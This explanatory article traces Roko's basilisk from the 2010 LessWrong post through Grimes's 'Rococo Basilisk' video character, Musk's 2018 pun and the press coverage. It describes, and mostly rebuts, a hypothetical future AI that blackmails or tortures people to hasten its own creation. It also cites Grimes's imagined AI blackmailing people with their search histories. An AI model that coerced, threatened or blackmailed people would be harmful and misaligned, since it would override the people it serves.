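# The "Rococo Basilisk" pun and how Roko's basilisk entered popular culture

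## What is Roko's basilisk, and who had heard of it before May 2018?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. In the scenario, a broadly benevolent future AI punishes people who knew it might one day exist but did not do what they could to help create it. The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance, and the name fits because, in Roko's argument, merely hearing about the AI puts a person in danger. The idea reached celebrity news on 7 May 2018, when Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted "Rococo Basilisk" and appeared with the musician Grimes at the Met Gala in New York. Grimes had already used the pun to name a character in a 2015 music video.

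### The argument of July 2010

Roko's readers expected that someone would eventually build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields, and they worried that it would destroy humanity unless its builders gave it the right goals. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). His research institute, then called the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied on donations.

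Roko was thinking about donations. In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, he argued that markets give people a selfish reason to do things that benefit others, while charity has no comparable system of incentives. The basilisk appeared the next day, 23 July, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which described a drastic incentive to donate. In a passage that LessWrong now reproduces on its page about the affair, Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that if all went well and a superintelligence arrived, it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who had known of the danger and given less than their entire disposable income.

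According to the argument, a benevolent superintelligence could prevent a vast amount of death and suffering, so more people die or suffer with each day of delay. RationalWiki, a critical wiki, puts the deaths at more than 150,000 a day in its article *Roko's basilisk*. The AI's own values therefore give it a reason to want to exist sooner. It cannot change the past, but someone alive today can think about what sort of agent it would be and predict how it would treat people who had held back their help. A donor who fears punishment gives more now, and the AI arrives earlier. The threat works only on people who have thought about such an AI, since nobody else can make the prediction, so everyone else could enjoy the good future unpunished. Roko supposed that people who had considered this very argument would be the most likely targets.

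LessWrong users call this manoeuvre acausal blackmail, a threat that works, if at all, because the victim can predict it, without any message or physical influence from the blackmailer. Roko did not invent the idea. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Stuart Armstrong had written about it on the forum in March 2010, drawing on a workshop where Yudkowsky spoke, and people at the institute were discussing something like the basilisk by July. Roko also supposed that the AI might simulate the people concerned, first to predict them and then to punish them. That part troubles only readers who regard an accurate simulation of themselves as themselves. Yudkowsky held this view, but many people do not.

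Roko considered whether his readers should respond by giving more money, but thought this might backfire, because an AI with CEV would have more reason to punish someone who responded to threats. His post, which also mentions Musk, instead proposed buying a lottery ticket and promising any winnings to AI research, on the theory that the ticket would win in some branch of the quantum universe. In the comments he made a more practical suggestion, that the designers replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", x-risk being short for existential risk. Roko was offering a reason *not* to build the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, although many later retellings reverse his point.

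### Why the threat fails

Suppose that fear of the AI has led some people to help it, and that their help was worth D units of resources. Punishing those who did nothing would use up 1 unit, leaving the AI with D − 1 instead of D. Punishment can't increase a benefit the AI has already received, so the AI has no reason to carry out its threat, however large D is. Anyone who sees this in advance has no reason to be afraid. Commenters on LessWrong raised this objection at once, and Yudkowsky later called it the "most blatant obstacle" to the idea.

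That objection will be enough for most readers, but it did not fully settle the matter on LessWrong, because it relies on causal decision theory, in which an agent weighs only what its action will cause, and Yudkowsky had proposed a rival theory. He was motivated by puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma, not by blackmail. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. If the players are identical copies, certain to make the same move, the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each. A causal decision theorist still defects, because defecting pays $5 more if the copy cooperates and $1 more if the copy defects, so both copies get $1.

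In timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's alternative, an agent takes account of other agents whose reasoning is correlated with its own, so it cooperates with its copy and gets the $10. It can cooperate even with a player far away in space or time. For example, suppose an agent called Alice has read the source code of a later agent, Bob, before anyone has switched him on. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. If Bob reasons causally, Alice can see from the code that he would never bother to punish her. If he uses TDT, his choice is linked to her prediction of it, much as the two copies' moves are linked.

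If Bob is disposed to punish, people in the past foresaw punishment and paid. Otherwise, they foresaw no punishment and kept their money. Bob is therefore comparing D − 1 with 0 rather than with D, so punishing is better for him whenever D is greater than 1.

Yudkowsky replied on Reddit in August 2014 that the link between prediction and behaviour does not exist in our case. Alice has Bob's source code, but nobody has anything like that for an unbuilt superintelligence, and he wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knows enough to become a victim even by trying. Someone who only imagines the AI will feel the same fear whether the real one would punish or bluff, so the AI is again choosing between D − 1 for punishing and D for bluffing, and it does better to bluff.

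His second answer, which already appeared in his first angry comment in 2010, was to refuse. If a person never gives in to threats of this kind, threatening that person gains nothing, and carrying out the threat only leaves the threatener worse off.

| The person today | The AI punishes | The AI does not punish |
|---|---|---|
| Fears the AI, whatever it would really do | D − 1 | D |
| Correctly predicts the AI and gives in to threats | D − 1 | 0 |
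| Never gives in to threats | −1 | 0 |

The AI has a motive only in the middle row, which describes nobody alive. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. He also thought it absurd to call an AI friendly if it tortured people, since torture and blackmail violate the values it is supposed to serve. The novelist Charles Stross added that if the superintelligence emerges from a long series of self-improving predecessors, people alive now will have had only a remote part in its creation, so it would be strange to blame them.

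According to LessWrong, no one has formally shown which decision theories in the TDT family would give in to blackmail, or when. Whatever the answer, no human is in Alice's position.

### Yudkowsky's reaction and the ban

Yudkowsky responded to Roko's post with a comment that called him "you idiot" and put its main warning in capitals. The anthropologist Beth Singler dates the comment to 24 July 2010 in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018). Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should think about blackmailing superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive, because only such thinking could give them one. He was also reacting to Roko's remark that someone at the institute had worried about the scenario to the point of "terrible nightmares". Within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*, he had deleted the post and the discussion. He banned the topic and left a notice saying that the post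 had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

Yudkowsky later said, again on Reddit, that he had not believed Roko's argument. "I very foolishly yelled at him, called him an idiot", he wrote, explaining that he was shocked to see someone who thought he had found a harmful idea promptly publish it. He regarded the post as a potential information hazard, meaning that spreading it might itself do harm. He said Roko's version was obviously wrong but some unknown variant might not be, and he deleted all of it because no reader stood to gain from any version.

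Yudkowsky was explaining his own embarrassment after the fact, so his account deserves some caution. His 2010 comment partly supports it. In the comment, he advised ignoring acausal blackmail and doubted that Roko, or even he himself, knew enough about a superintelligence to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". That is much stronger than a complaint about bad manners, and people had some reason to read it as alarm.

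Roko left the site and deleted his posts and comments. When he visited again some months later, he wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", and estimated the probability of harm at roughly 1 in 500. The ban lasted about five years. Moderators went through old threads, leaving pages of deleted comments. According to *Roko's basilisk*, most of what they removed was counterargument, which made it harder for frightened readers to find reasons not to worry.

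### From a deleted post to HBO

Censoring something on the internet tends to draw attention to it, and the basilisk became a standard example. For some months LessWrong users referred to "the Forbidden Post". A user called cousin_it coined the present name in early 2011, based on an earlier comparison to David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988). In the story, images that Langford called basilisks destroy the minds of people who see them.

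With LessWrong silent, RationalWiki became the main source. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph there about an idea so horrible that LessWrong had to suppress it, adding "Yes they really do believe that." The evidence for this was Yudkowsky's behaviour. The paragraph grew into an article, whose editors didn't have the original discussion and mistakenly thought Roko was trying to raise support for Yudkowsky's project. A 2021 copy still opens by linking the basilisk to financial support for such AI, and mentions only much further down that Roko was pointing out a flaw in CEV. The editors also wrote a long section of reassurance, because distressed LessWrong readers had begun to email them for help.

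Other sites drew on this account. On 15 June 2014 a member of the community weblog MetaFilter posted about the idea under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), in sentences that match RationalWiki's almost word for word. A month later David Auerbach wrote about it in the online magazine Slate, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach understood that the supposed danger lay in thinking about the AI while committed to TDT, and wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed all the premises, which made the basilisk "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them. Business Insider ran a much simpler version that year, with the moral that people had better help the robots improve the world or the robots would kill them. That version left out Roko's purpose and the objections to his argument.

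The oddest of these introductions was probably the xkcd webcomic *AI-Box Experiment*, which Randall Munroe published on 21 November 2014. In it, a stick figure ignores his companion's protests and lets a superintelligence out of a box, and it demands to go back in. The basilisk appears only in the text shown when a reader hovers over the picture. According to explain xkcd's *1450*, the speaker in that text is building an AI to torment "everyone who failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people". To get the joke, readers had to know that such people existed or look them up. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, users expected new visitors and were unhappy that RationalWiki was the top Google result. One user wondered what percentage of xkcd's readers would have any idea what the basilisk was, and another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for Yudkowsky's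 institute.

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own explanation. Rob Bensinger, a contributor to the site, published corrections alongside it. He wrote that other users had rejected Roko's argument from the start, but the ban had kept them from saying so. He also wrote that Roko had not been soliciting donations. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's door, Roko had replied that he sided with the mob. Bensinger also complained that journalists made decision theory sound like a hobby of one internet forum, when professional philosophers disagree about it too.

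A 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users included a question about whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, another 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Respondents were self-selected, and a person can feel anxious about an argument without accepting it, so these figures do not measure how many users believed it. They show that some users did feel distress, but they fit poorly with the idea that the forum was terrified.

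By then, Roko's basilisk had appeared in fiction. Fred Van Lente based an issue of the comic *Magnus: Robot Fighter* on it, and Andrew Hickey set a murder mystery, *The Basilisk Murders*, at a convention of people who fear it. Both works were for readers who already liked science fiction, while television offered a broader audience. On 22 April 2018, HBO broadcast "Facial Recognition", the fifth episode of the fifth season of its comedy "Silicon Valley". In the episode, the gloomy programmer Gilfoyle agrees to work with an AI company and gives Roko's basilisk as his reason. He says that if an all-powerful AI is inevitable, "our digital overlords will punish those of us" who did nothing to bring them to power. He then asks his boss, Richard, for an email confirming that he helped, so that the overlords will have a written record.

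Richard has never heard of the basilisk, and viewers can follow the scene without having heard of it either. TheWrap's *‘Silicon Valley’ Fact Check* confirmed that the thought experiment existed outside the show and traced it to LessWrong, but explained it as the theory that "a malevolent AI" would want to remove any risk to its existence, including its human creators. Roko's AI is benevolent, and it punishes people to bring about its own creation sooner, not to defend itself. The same article compared Gilfoyle's worries about AI with Musk's, as did Hidden Remote's *How HBO is prepping us for the A.I. revolution* (2018), written on the night of the broadcast. Musk's tweet came fifteen days after the broadcast.

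## What was the pun, and how did it link Grimes and Musk?

Grimes, the Canadian musician and producer Claire Boucher, used the pun two and a half years before Musk tweeted it. It was the name of a character in her video "Flesh Without Blood/Life in the Vivid Dream", released on 26 October 2015, shortly before her album *Art Angels*. She wrote, directed, edited and coloured the video, and played the main parts. Her brother, Mac Boucher, was the cinematographer.

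### The queen in the purple wig

The seven-minute video has two acts, each set to a different song from the album. *Grimes Releases "Flesh Without Blood/Life in the Vivid Dream" Video* (Strauss and Beauchemin, 2015), published the day the video came out, describes a Marie Antoinette outfit with a purple wig, angel wings with a pink cowboy hat, opaque white contact lenses, and a lot of fake blood. In the first act, the Marie Antoinette figure runs around a basketball court, and the angel jumps on a bed strewn with dollar bills and rose petals. The angel also stabs Marie Antoinette. In the slower second act, Grimes staggers along a road, bleeding.

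The credits named the characters "LV.", "Roccoco Basilisk", "Kill V. Maim" and "Skreechy Bat". Grimes described them that December in an interview with the music channel Fuse, *Grimes Explains the 4 Characters in Her "Flesh Without Blood" Video* (2015). Skreechy Bat was Grimes as she pictured herself when writing music. Kill V. Maim was "just the vampire", and LV., which Fuse spelled "I.V.", was a demonic overlord whom she was too embarrassed to describe properly. She introduced Roccoco Basilisk by saying, "I don't know if you've heard of Roko's Basilisk." The character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" and was "also kind of like Marie Antoinette".

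That remark explains both halves of the pun. "Roko's" sounds much like "Rococo", the ornate style of eighteenth-century France, and the person many people would picture in Rococo surroundings is Marie Antoinette, the French queen whom the revolutionaries guillotined in 1793. The character has a Rococo wig and dress and suffers a fate taken from Roko's basilisk.

Grimes changed Roko's idea. In Roko's argument the basilisk is the AI, or the dangerous thought of it, but in the video the victim has that name. Roko's AI also spares anyone who gives enough help, whereas Grimes's character is doomed, and Grimes did not say what the character had done, or failed to do, to deserve it. The similar sound of "Roko" and "Rococo" is enough to explain the joke. Marie Antoinette also suits the part fairly well, because the revolutionaries punished her partly for her conduct before they came to power, though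 Grimes did not offer that reading to Fuse.

The character's fate also shouldn't be read as a prediction by Grimes. In a short documentary that Complex (2015) quoted, she said she had started developing other characters because "Grimes as one person cannot represent more than a couple of ideas". She described them as "really abstract from who I am".

The first reports on the video missed the reference. Strauss and Beauchemin copied the four names from the credits without comment. The Independent's *Grimes new album Art Angels* repeated them, adding that the characters were "apparently" called this. Jones (2015), in *Grimes takes Halloween to new levels in her freaky video*, enjoyed the murderous angel and the "neon-coloured Marie Antoinette-style character" but named neither. None of the three mentioned Roko or AI. The extra "c" in the credits' spelling probably made the reference harder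 to spot, and a journalist who had never heard of the basilisk would have had no reason to look it up. Some viewers may still have understood the joke at once, and from December anyone could read the explanation on Fuse's site.

### Who contacted whom in 2018

On 7 May 2018 Page Six, the gossip column of the New York Post, reported that Musk and Grimes had been quietly dating and would walk the red carpet together at that evening's Met Gala. Fox News republished the report, which relied on unnamed sources. One source said the pair had met online about a month earlier through a joke that Musk was planning to tweet. According to the source, Musk had been "researching the idea of joking about Rococo Basilisk", discovered that Grimes had already made the joke, and "reached out to her". The source added that, according to Grimes, nobody had understood the joke in the previous three years.

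On this account, Musk thought of the pun independently, looked it up, found the video and wrote to Grimes, all by about early April. He tweeted "Rococo basilisk" on 7 May, the day of the gala, when the two had already met through the joke. Page Six took the tweet as a tease of the couple's appearance that night, according to Stereogum's *Elon Musk Is Dating Grimes?*.

HBO broadcast Gilfoyle's speech about the basilisk in "Silicon Valley" on 22 April, too late to have prompted Musk's joke if he was in touch with Grimes by early April. That timing is uncertain, though, because it relies on a gossip column's source, who said "around a month" and was probably estimating. Roko's original post, from July 2010, mentions Musk, but that does not show that Musk ever read it. By 2018 he could have come across the idea in Slate, in xkcd or in conversation with people who worked on AI.

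Page Six's sources were right about the gala, which suggests that they were close to Grimes and Musk, but they may also have wanted to tell a charming story about the couple. Much of the coverage that day repeated the same report and added no evidence. The Stereogum piece, which had first appeared in Spin, included the line "I literally do not understand what any of this means" and reproduced Page Six's paragraphs on the joke. Hughes (2018), in *Grimes Is Apparently Dating Elon Musk*, did add that the two had been having "plenty of playful back and forth on Twitter" lately, which fits with contact before 7 May.

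Better evidence came five years later from Walter Isaacson, who interviewed both of them for his biography *Elon Musk* (2023). He posted a passage about their meeting before the book came out, and Benzinga's *When Elon Met Grimes* summarised it. Musk was searching Google for a pun about Roko's basilisk when he found that Grimes had made it part of her video. They exchanged tweets, then direct messages and texts, and Musk invited her to Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. Dobrin (2023), in *Elon Musk Pursued Grimes with Wild Autopilot Ride on Date, Book Says*, also reports that Musk approached Grimes on Twitter. Dobrin quotes Grimes's public response to the passage, "Your prose is beautiful walter", which raised no objection to the story.

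Isaacson and Page Six therefore broadly agree that Musk went looking for his own joke, found hers, and contacted her. This agreement supports the story but doesn't prove it, because the press had been repeating Page Six's version for five years by the time Isaacson published, and people tend to remember how they met in the version they have heard most often. The pun started the relationship, but Grimes told Isaacson that she had already met Musk once, in an elevator, when he was with the actress Amber Heard. She remembered that meeting as "super weird", with a lot of staring.

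Other retellings changed the details. Hughes put the reference in the song "Flesh Without Blood", but the character was named in the video's credits. The Conversation reported that Musk "tweeted Grimes about her music" and that she responded, whereas according to the biography, as quoted in a review in The Point, they started dating after a Twitter exchange about the basilisk itself. Both versions could be true if they refer to different messages. A more serious mistake is to treat the tweet of 7 May as Musk's first approach to Grimes, which would mean he first contacted her less than a day before the gala.

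Writers often credit Grimes directly with the line about nobody understanding the joke for three years, but it reached the public through Page Six's unnamed source, who was reporting what she had said. She may well have said it, but it seems somewhat exaggerated. The video was about two and a half years old at the time, and Grimes had explained the character to Fuse within weeks of releasing it.

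### "We Appreciate Power"

Grimes returned to the idea of AI rulers at the end of November 2018 with "We Appreciate Power", an industrial-sounding single featuring the singer HANA and the first release from her next album. According to the press text on the site of her record label, 4AD, she took inspiration from the North Korean band Moranbong and wrote the song from the perspective of a "Pro – A.I. Girl Group Propaganda machine" that uses song, dance, sex and fashion to spread goodwill towards AI. The text ends with a promise that if listeners simply play the song, "the future General AI overlords will see that you've supported their message" and will be less likely to delete the listeners' offspring.

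As with the line about the three years, it is unclear who wrote this one. The Fader's *Grimes returns with new single “We Appreciate Power”* (2018) presented the words as Grimes's own, while Business Insider credited them to her label, 4AD. They sound like her sense of humour, but the label may have written them for a press release.

The passage does not name the basilisk, but the joke depends on the similar idea that a future AI will treat people according to what they did before it came to power. Roko imagined an AI that might punish donors for giving less than their entire disposable income, while in the joke, playing a pop song once earns some credit. Hearing the song is also supposed to make people safer, even though in Roko's scenario they are put at risk by hearing about the AI.

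The press text also describes AI as "coming whether you want it or not", which removes the motive for Roko's threat. If nothing people do can affect the AI's arrival, it has no reason to threaten them into helping create it. They can only try to get on good terms with the future ruler in advance, which is more or less what Gilfoyle wanted from his email to Richard.

The doomed queen of 2015 has nothing to bargain with, and an AI will torture her for ever. The girl group of 2018 has sided with AI and expects to benefit, as in the lyric "AI will reward us when it reigns", which Time quoted in a later article on Grimes. The queen's story makes AI frightening, whereas the group is meant to make it attractive, though it also threatens the listener's children while promoting AI. Grimes said she had modelled the group on a propaganda machine, so a listener has good reason not to take its enthusiasm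 at face value.

Some fans assumed that she was being flippant, but Time wrote that she had "only doubled down in her devotion" to possible AI overlords, citing her AI-generated songs and art, a chatbot of herself, and software that lets other musicians sing in her voice. Most of these examples show enthusiasm for using AI rather than a desire for it to rule.

In Interview's *A Tale of Two Grimes*, the actress Brit Marling asked Grimes to name a technology that had not yet arrived but felt inevitable. Grimes said she feared an AI that would get online, see everybody's search history and start "blackmailing all of us into doing whatever it wants". She thought this would be much easier for it than a violent takeover, because "killing a lot of people seems hard". This is ordinary blackmail. The AI in her scenario already exists, holds people's secrets and can tell them what it wants, so nobody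 has to predict the behaviour of a machine that no one has built.

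## How did the press explain the thought experiment, and did it get it right?

Page Six explained the basilisk in two sentences in its report of 7 May 2018, which Fox News republished. It described the thought experiment as being about a future "where AI lords over the world" and could punish people who did not help it into existence. Musk's pun, it said, added the Rococo style, "perhaps pointing out that both concepts are complex, too extreme and ridiculous". This is a decent summary for a gossip column, but it doesn't explain why the AI would punish anyone. It also doesn't mention that hearing about the AI is supposed to be dangerous, so a reader can't tell why anyone would call it a basilisk.

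### How the gossip item spread

Several entertainment sites reused those sentences, including Stereogum and Jezebel, whose *Elon Musk and Grimes, a Match Made in the Belly* first called the joke "weird and complicated". Gizmodo's *I Had No Idea Who Grimes Is* also quoted them at length, but only after a one-clause summary that changed "punish" to "eternally torturing". The writer may have taken that from Grimes's description of her doomed queen, which Page Six had also quoted.

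Other writers hardly mentioned the idea. Robinson, in *Elon Musk may be dating pop musician Grimes*, a Business Insider story that the South China Morning Post also ran, referred to a joke about artificial intelligence. Six days after the gala, Morris (2018), in Fortune's *4 Reasons Elon Musk and Grimes Make a Perfect Couple*, called it "an obscure joke about artificial intelligence" and never named the basilisk. The A.V. Club's *Please enjoy the heartwarming story of how Grimes and Elon Musk began* did explain the idea in its own words. It called the basilisk "a spooky internet campfire story" and said the superintelligence's job was to save humanity, a detail that Page Six did not include.

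Longer explanations soon followed. Daniel Oberhaus wrote one for Vice on 8 May, and the next day the science news site Live Science published Stephanie Pappas's *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date* (2018). The Canadian magazine Maclean's ran a column the same week. On 17 May The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, published an explanation by Sophie Ward, a doctoral student at Goldsmiths in London.

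Other sites soon republished two of these articles. Space.com, a sister site of Live Science, ran Pappas's, and The Next Web ran Ward's on 19 May as *This creepy thought experiment about a serpent king* (2018). Ward's text was almost unchanged, but the new headline wrongly described the thought experiment as being about the serpent king, the basilisk of medieval legend, which Ward had mentioned in her opening lines. Anyone who looked up the pun that month could have found many pages, but far fewer independent attempts to explain it.

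### Four explanations compared

Roko imagined a benevolent AI that would punish only people who had known about it, because fear of punishment would lead them to help sooner. He treated this as a reason not to build such an AI. The table compares the four longer articles and Page Six's item with that argument and with what is known about the deletion and the tweet.

| | Page Six | Vice | Live Science | The Conversation | Maclean's |
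|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is benevolent | Missing | Yes | Yes | Missing | No, "malevolent" |
| Only those who knew are in danger | Missing | Inconsistent | Yes | Implied | Roughly |
| Why a future threat could matter now | Missing | Wrong | Partly | Confused | Mostly |
| Objections | None | Mentioned, not explained | One | None | The main one |
| Roko argued against building it | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
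| Why Yudkowsky deleted the post | Missing | Mostly right | Right | No mention of the deletion | Partly right |
| Wording of the tweet | Pun right, no tweet | Wrong | Pun wrong, no tweet | No tweet | Right in the embedded tweet, wrong in the text |

Vice was the only one of the four to name CEV, which it described as a program that makes a superintelligence optimise its actions for human good. But it left out Roko's interest in how the *expectation* of punishment would affect people before the AI existed. In Vice's account, the AI never stops pursuing its goal because things could always be a bit better, and anyone who isn't working to create it "is impeding progress and should be eliminated". An AI that can eliminate people already exists, so killing those who didn't help create it removes no obstacle. Vice also describes the AI as killing people, although the sentence it quotes from Yudkowsky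 is about AIs that would "torture people who had the thought".

Vice was also inconsistent about whom the AI would target. It first said the AI would come for everyone who didn't help, but a paragraph later it told readers they had lost their excuse by reading the article, which makes sense only if ignorance would have protected them. Pappas was much more explicit that people who never knew about the possibility are "in the clear".

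The column in Maclean's wrongly described the AI as "malevolent". A malevolent AI might torture people for any reason or none, but Roko's argument is puzzling because a *good* AI seems to have a reason to do it. Still, the column came closest to explaining how the threat could matter today, by noting that the idea might become a self-fulfilling prophecy if people built the AI "out of fear of being blackmailed or tortured". That is half of Roko's mechanism. The other half is why the AI would carry out the threat once it had been built, which takes some decision theory to explain.

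Ward tried to explain the thought experiment using Newcomb's paradox, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. In the usual version, one box holds $1,000 and another holds either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the second. A very reliable predictor has already filled them, and put in the million only if it expected the player to take just the second box. A causal decision theorist takes both, since the contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000. The argument for taking only the second box is that players who do so nearly always get $1 million, while those who take both nearly always get $1,000.

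According to Ward, the paradox lies in whether the player believes the predictor is infallible, but two people can agree completely about the predictor's record and still disagree about which boxes to take. Ward also compared the player to a person today who must decide whether to "help to create or stall" the AI. In Roko's argument, the person today is the predictor and the AI is the player. The AI moves later, when the help it received is as fixed as the money in the boxes. An AI that would take both boxes would therefore have no reason to punish anyone, while an AI that would take only one might punish, if people really had predicted its choice. Newcomb's paradox was a good choice of example, but the article would have given readers the wrong idea of how it applies.

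Ward's account of the AI's motives is also hard to follow. Ward compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a sensible bet because the possible reward is infinite, and adds that both "assume a vengeful Almighty". Later, Ward writes that the AI is not deliberately vengeful and tortures people who resisted its creation because this "helps to deter insurrection". Ordinary deterrence works on people who can see the punishment, but Roko's AI was supposed to influence people who would never see it unless they lived long enough or the AI simulated them. Maclean's did remark that eternal torture seems to require a victim inside a simulation that the AI controls.

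### The deletion and the jokes about doom

Pappas gave the best account of Yudkowsky's behaviour. She quoted both reasons he gave for the ban in 2010 and reported his later explanation on Reddit, where he regretted the outburst. She also included his view that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would not torture people, so readers learned that he did not believe the idea he had banned. Vice quoted him at length on his "emotional shock" and mentioned "technical obstacles in decision theory" without describing any of them.

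Only Maclean's gave the more basic objection, that the AI gains nothing by punishing people after it exists. The columnist called it "the most obvious rebuttal" but still joked that the column had tied readers to the conspiracy, signing off with "Sorry about that." Pappas made the same apology, and Vice told its readers they were now "technically implicated". The joke probably did nobody much harm, but it worked differently for Maclean's readers, who had just been told why the threat fails.

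The Conversation never mentioned the deletion. It said that Yudkowsky was unhappy and considered the post an information hazard, which it defined as a risk from spreading "(true) information". The word in brackets suggests that he thought Roko was right. The article's quotation from his outburst was mostly insult, because an ellipsis after "you idiot" replaced the substance of the comment: his warning about blackmail, his advice to ignore it, and his doubt that anyone knew enough to be in danger.

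The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, returned to the subject on 10 November 2018 and repeated that abridged quotation. It left out the ellipsis, so two sentences that were far apart in the original appeared to be consecutive. The Herald dated Roko's post to 2011, called Yudkowsky "she", and claimed that his mind "seems to have collapsed" when he read it. It described a friendly AI that simulates a near-infinite number of universes in order to understand everything, tries to hasten its own birth in each of them, and rewards the people who are building it. This, it suggested, might account for the wealth of Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Roko did suppose that the AI might simulate people, but the multiverse and the favoured billionaires are not part of the thought experiment. The Herald also warned that people who learn of the basilisk often spend the rest of their lives in torment, but most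 respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey said it had never made them anxious.

Even so, The Herald did better than Maclean's on one point, because it described the AI as friendly. Its explanation of why people find the idea terrifying follows Vice's almost phrase by phrase, so it was probably working from that article. It also repeated Vice's misquotation of the tweet as "Rococo's Basilisk". Stereogum's *The Week Grimes And Elon Musk Broke The Internet* (2018) reported what Musk had actually written, "Rococo basilisk", and said he followed it with a link to Wikipedia's page on Rococo. Gizmodo and Live Science also added the "'s", as did Maclean's, a few lines below the tweet itself. Some outlets may have copied the error, but anyone with "Roko's basilisk" in mind could make it independently.

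### The conclusion nobody reported

None of the four articles reported that Roko was arguing *against* building the AI. Pappas did quote Roko's remark that the punishment would be "unjust" but "oh-so-very utilitarian", which hinted at his position. Roko meant the remark as a criticism, but in the article it reads more like an excuse for the AI.

Rob Bensinger had already complained about this mistake in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). He found it in Business Insider and on a site called Outer Places, which reported that Roko claimed everyone should work to appease an omnipotent AI. Bensinger attributed the mistake to a simple confusion in logic. Roko asserted that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who held back. Someone who accepts that conditional may decide to start donating, or may decide that nobody should build such an AI. Roko took the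 second view, so a writer who reports only the conditional and adds that readers should therefore help build the AI has supplied a conclusion that Roko rejected.

Bensinger also blamed the temptation to treat unfamiliar ideas as versions of religious ones, which seems right for the 2018 articles. Ward, Maclean's and The Herald all brought in Pascal's wager, and the comparison captures the small sacrifice made now to avoid a terrible punishment later. But people can influence what kind of AI they build, and Roko's practical suggestion was to design a different one. The comparison leaves out that option, because a person facing Pascal's wager can't affect whether God exists and can only obey or take the risk.

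Journalists didn't need to reconstruct the deleted forum thread, which would have been a lot to expect within a day or two of the gala. LessWrong's own page, *Roko's basilisk*, had been public since October 2015. It gave Roko's conclusion in one sentence and reproduced the Reddit comment that Vice quoted.

### Musk's warnings and the documentary

Vice wrote that it was "no surprise" that the basilisk appealed to Musk, who had often warned about superintelligence. It cited his part in creating OpenAI and his "sponsoring" of *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary about the dangers of AI. Pappas made the same connection and quoted Musk's comments from the film.

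The documentary premiered on 5 April 2018. Its director, Chris Paine, had previously made *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, and Musk was one of the people he interviewed. The day after the premiere, Musk tweeted that nothing would affect the future of humanity more than "digital super-intelligence" (Fortune, 2018). In an announcement quoted by Digital Trends (2018), he said he was paying for the world to see the film free that weekend. "Sponsoring" is a loose word for this, since it could suggest that he paid for the film to be made. Page Six's source put his first contact with Grimes at about the same time, so AI was evidently on his mind then, but the timing doesn't prove what inspired the pun.

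Musk's best-known line in the film concerns "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape". Fortune took the dictator to be whoever develops a superintelligence. According to GeekWire, Musk was contrasting evil leaders such as Hitler, whose power was limited because they would eventually die, with a computer that never would. GeekWire's reading makes better sense of "immortal", since a human developer would still die.

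Pappas also quoted Musk's comparison of humanity to an anthill in the path of a new road. The builders destroy the anthill even though they don't hate ants. This fear is very different from Roko's. Musk's AI destroys people because they are in the way, regardless of what they did before it existed. Roko's AI cares about humanity and singles people out according to what they knew and how much they gave. Vice's mistaken account, in which the AI kills people as obstacles, is much closer to Musk's anthill than to Roko's post. Perhaps Oberhaus had the more familiar worry in mind.

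The joke and the warnings share a subject, but a person could easily take the anthill warning seriously and still find the basilisk ridiculous. Page Six's source said that Musk and Grimes were "both poking fun at AI", and neither Vice nor Live Science reported any statement from Musk about Roko's argument. Pappas suggested that Musk might also like the idea because Roko's post had praised him as someone "single-handedly changing the faces of high-impact industries" who would be in the AI's good graces. The Herald instead cast him as an opponent of the AI, noted that he had so far escaped punishment, and raised the possibility that he was the AI in disguise.

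### Did the couple take the idea into the mainstream?

Maclean's credited "Grusk", as the press had started calling the couple, with "single-handedly" taking the basilisk from internet forums into mainstream media. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Slate and Business Insider had explained the idea to general readers in 2014, and HBO had put it in a sitcom in April 2018. The 2018 articles depended on the earlier ones. Vice repeated Slate's headline when it wrote that people often cite the basilisk as the "most terrifying thought experiment of all time". Since people already cited the idea often on 8 May, it could not have been confined to forums on 6 May.

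The columnist was partly joking, and went on to ask whether a future AI had arranged the romance. A weaker claim holds up better, which is that the gala gave editors with no particular interest in AI a reason to explain an eight-year-old forum post. The column is an example, since the columnist admitted being led into celebrity romance, "the cheapest of all column fodder". People who opened Slate's article in 2014 had chosen to read about a thought experiment, while many readers of Page Six or Jezebel had come for the gala and came across the basilisk by accident, in Page Six's two sentences about it.

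## Did the episode change how people see warnings about AI?

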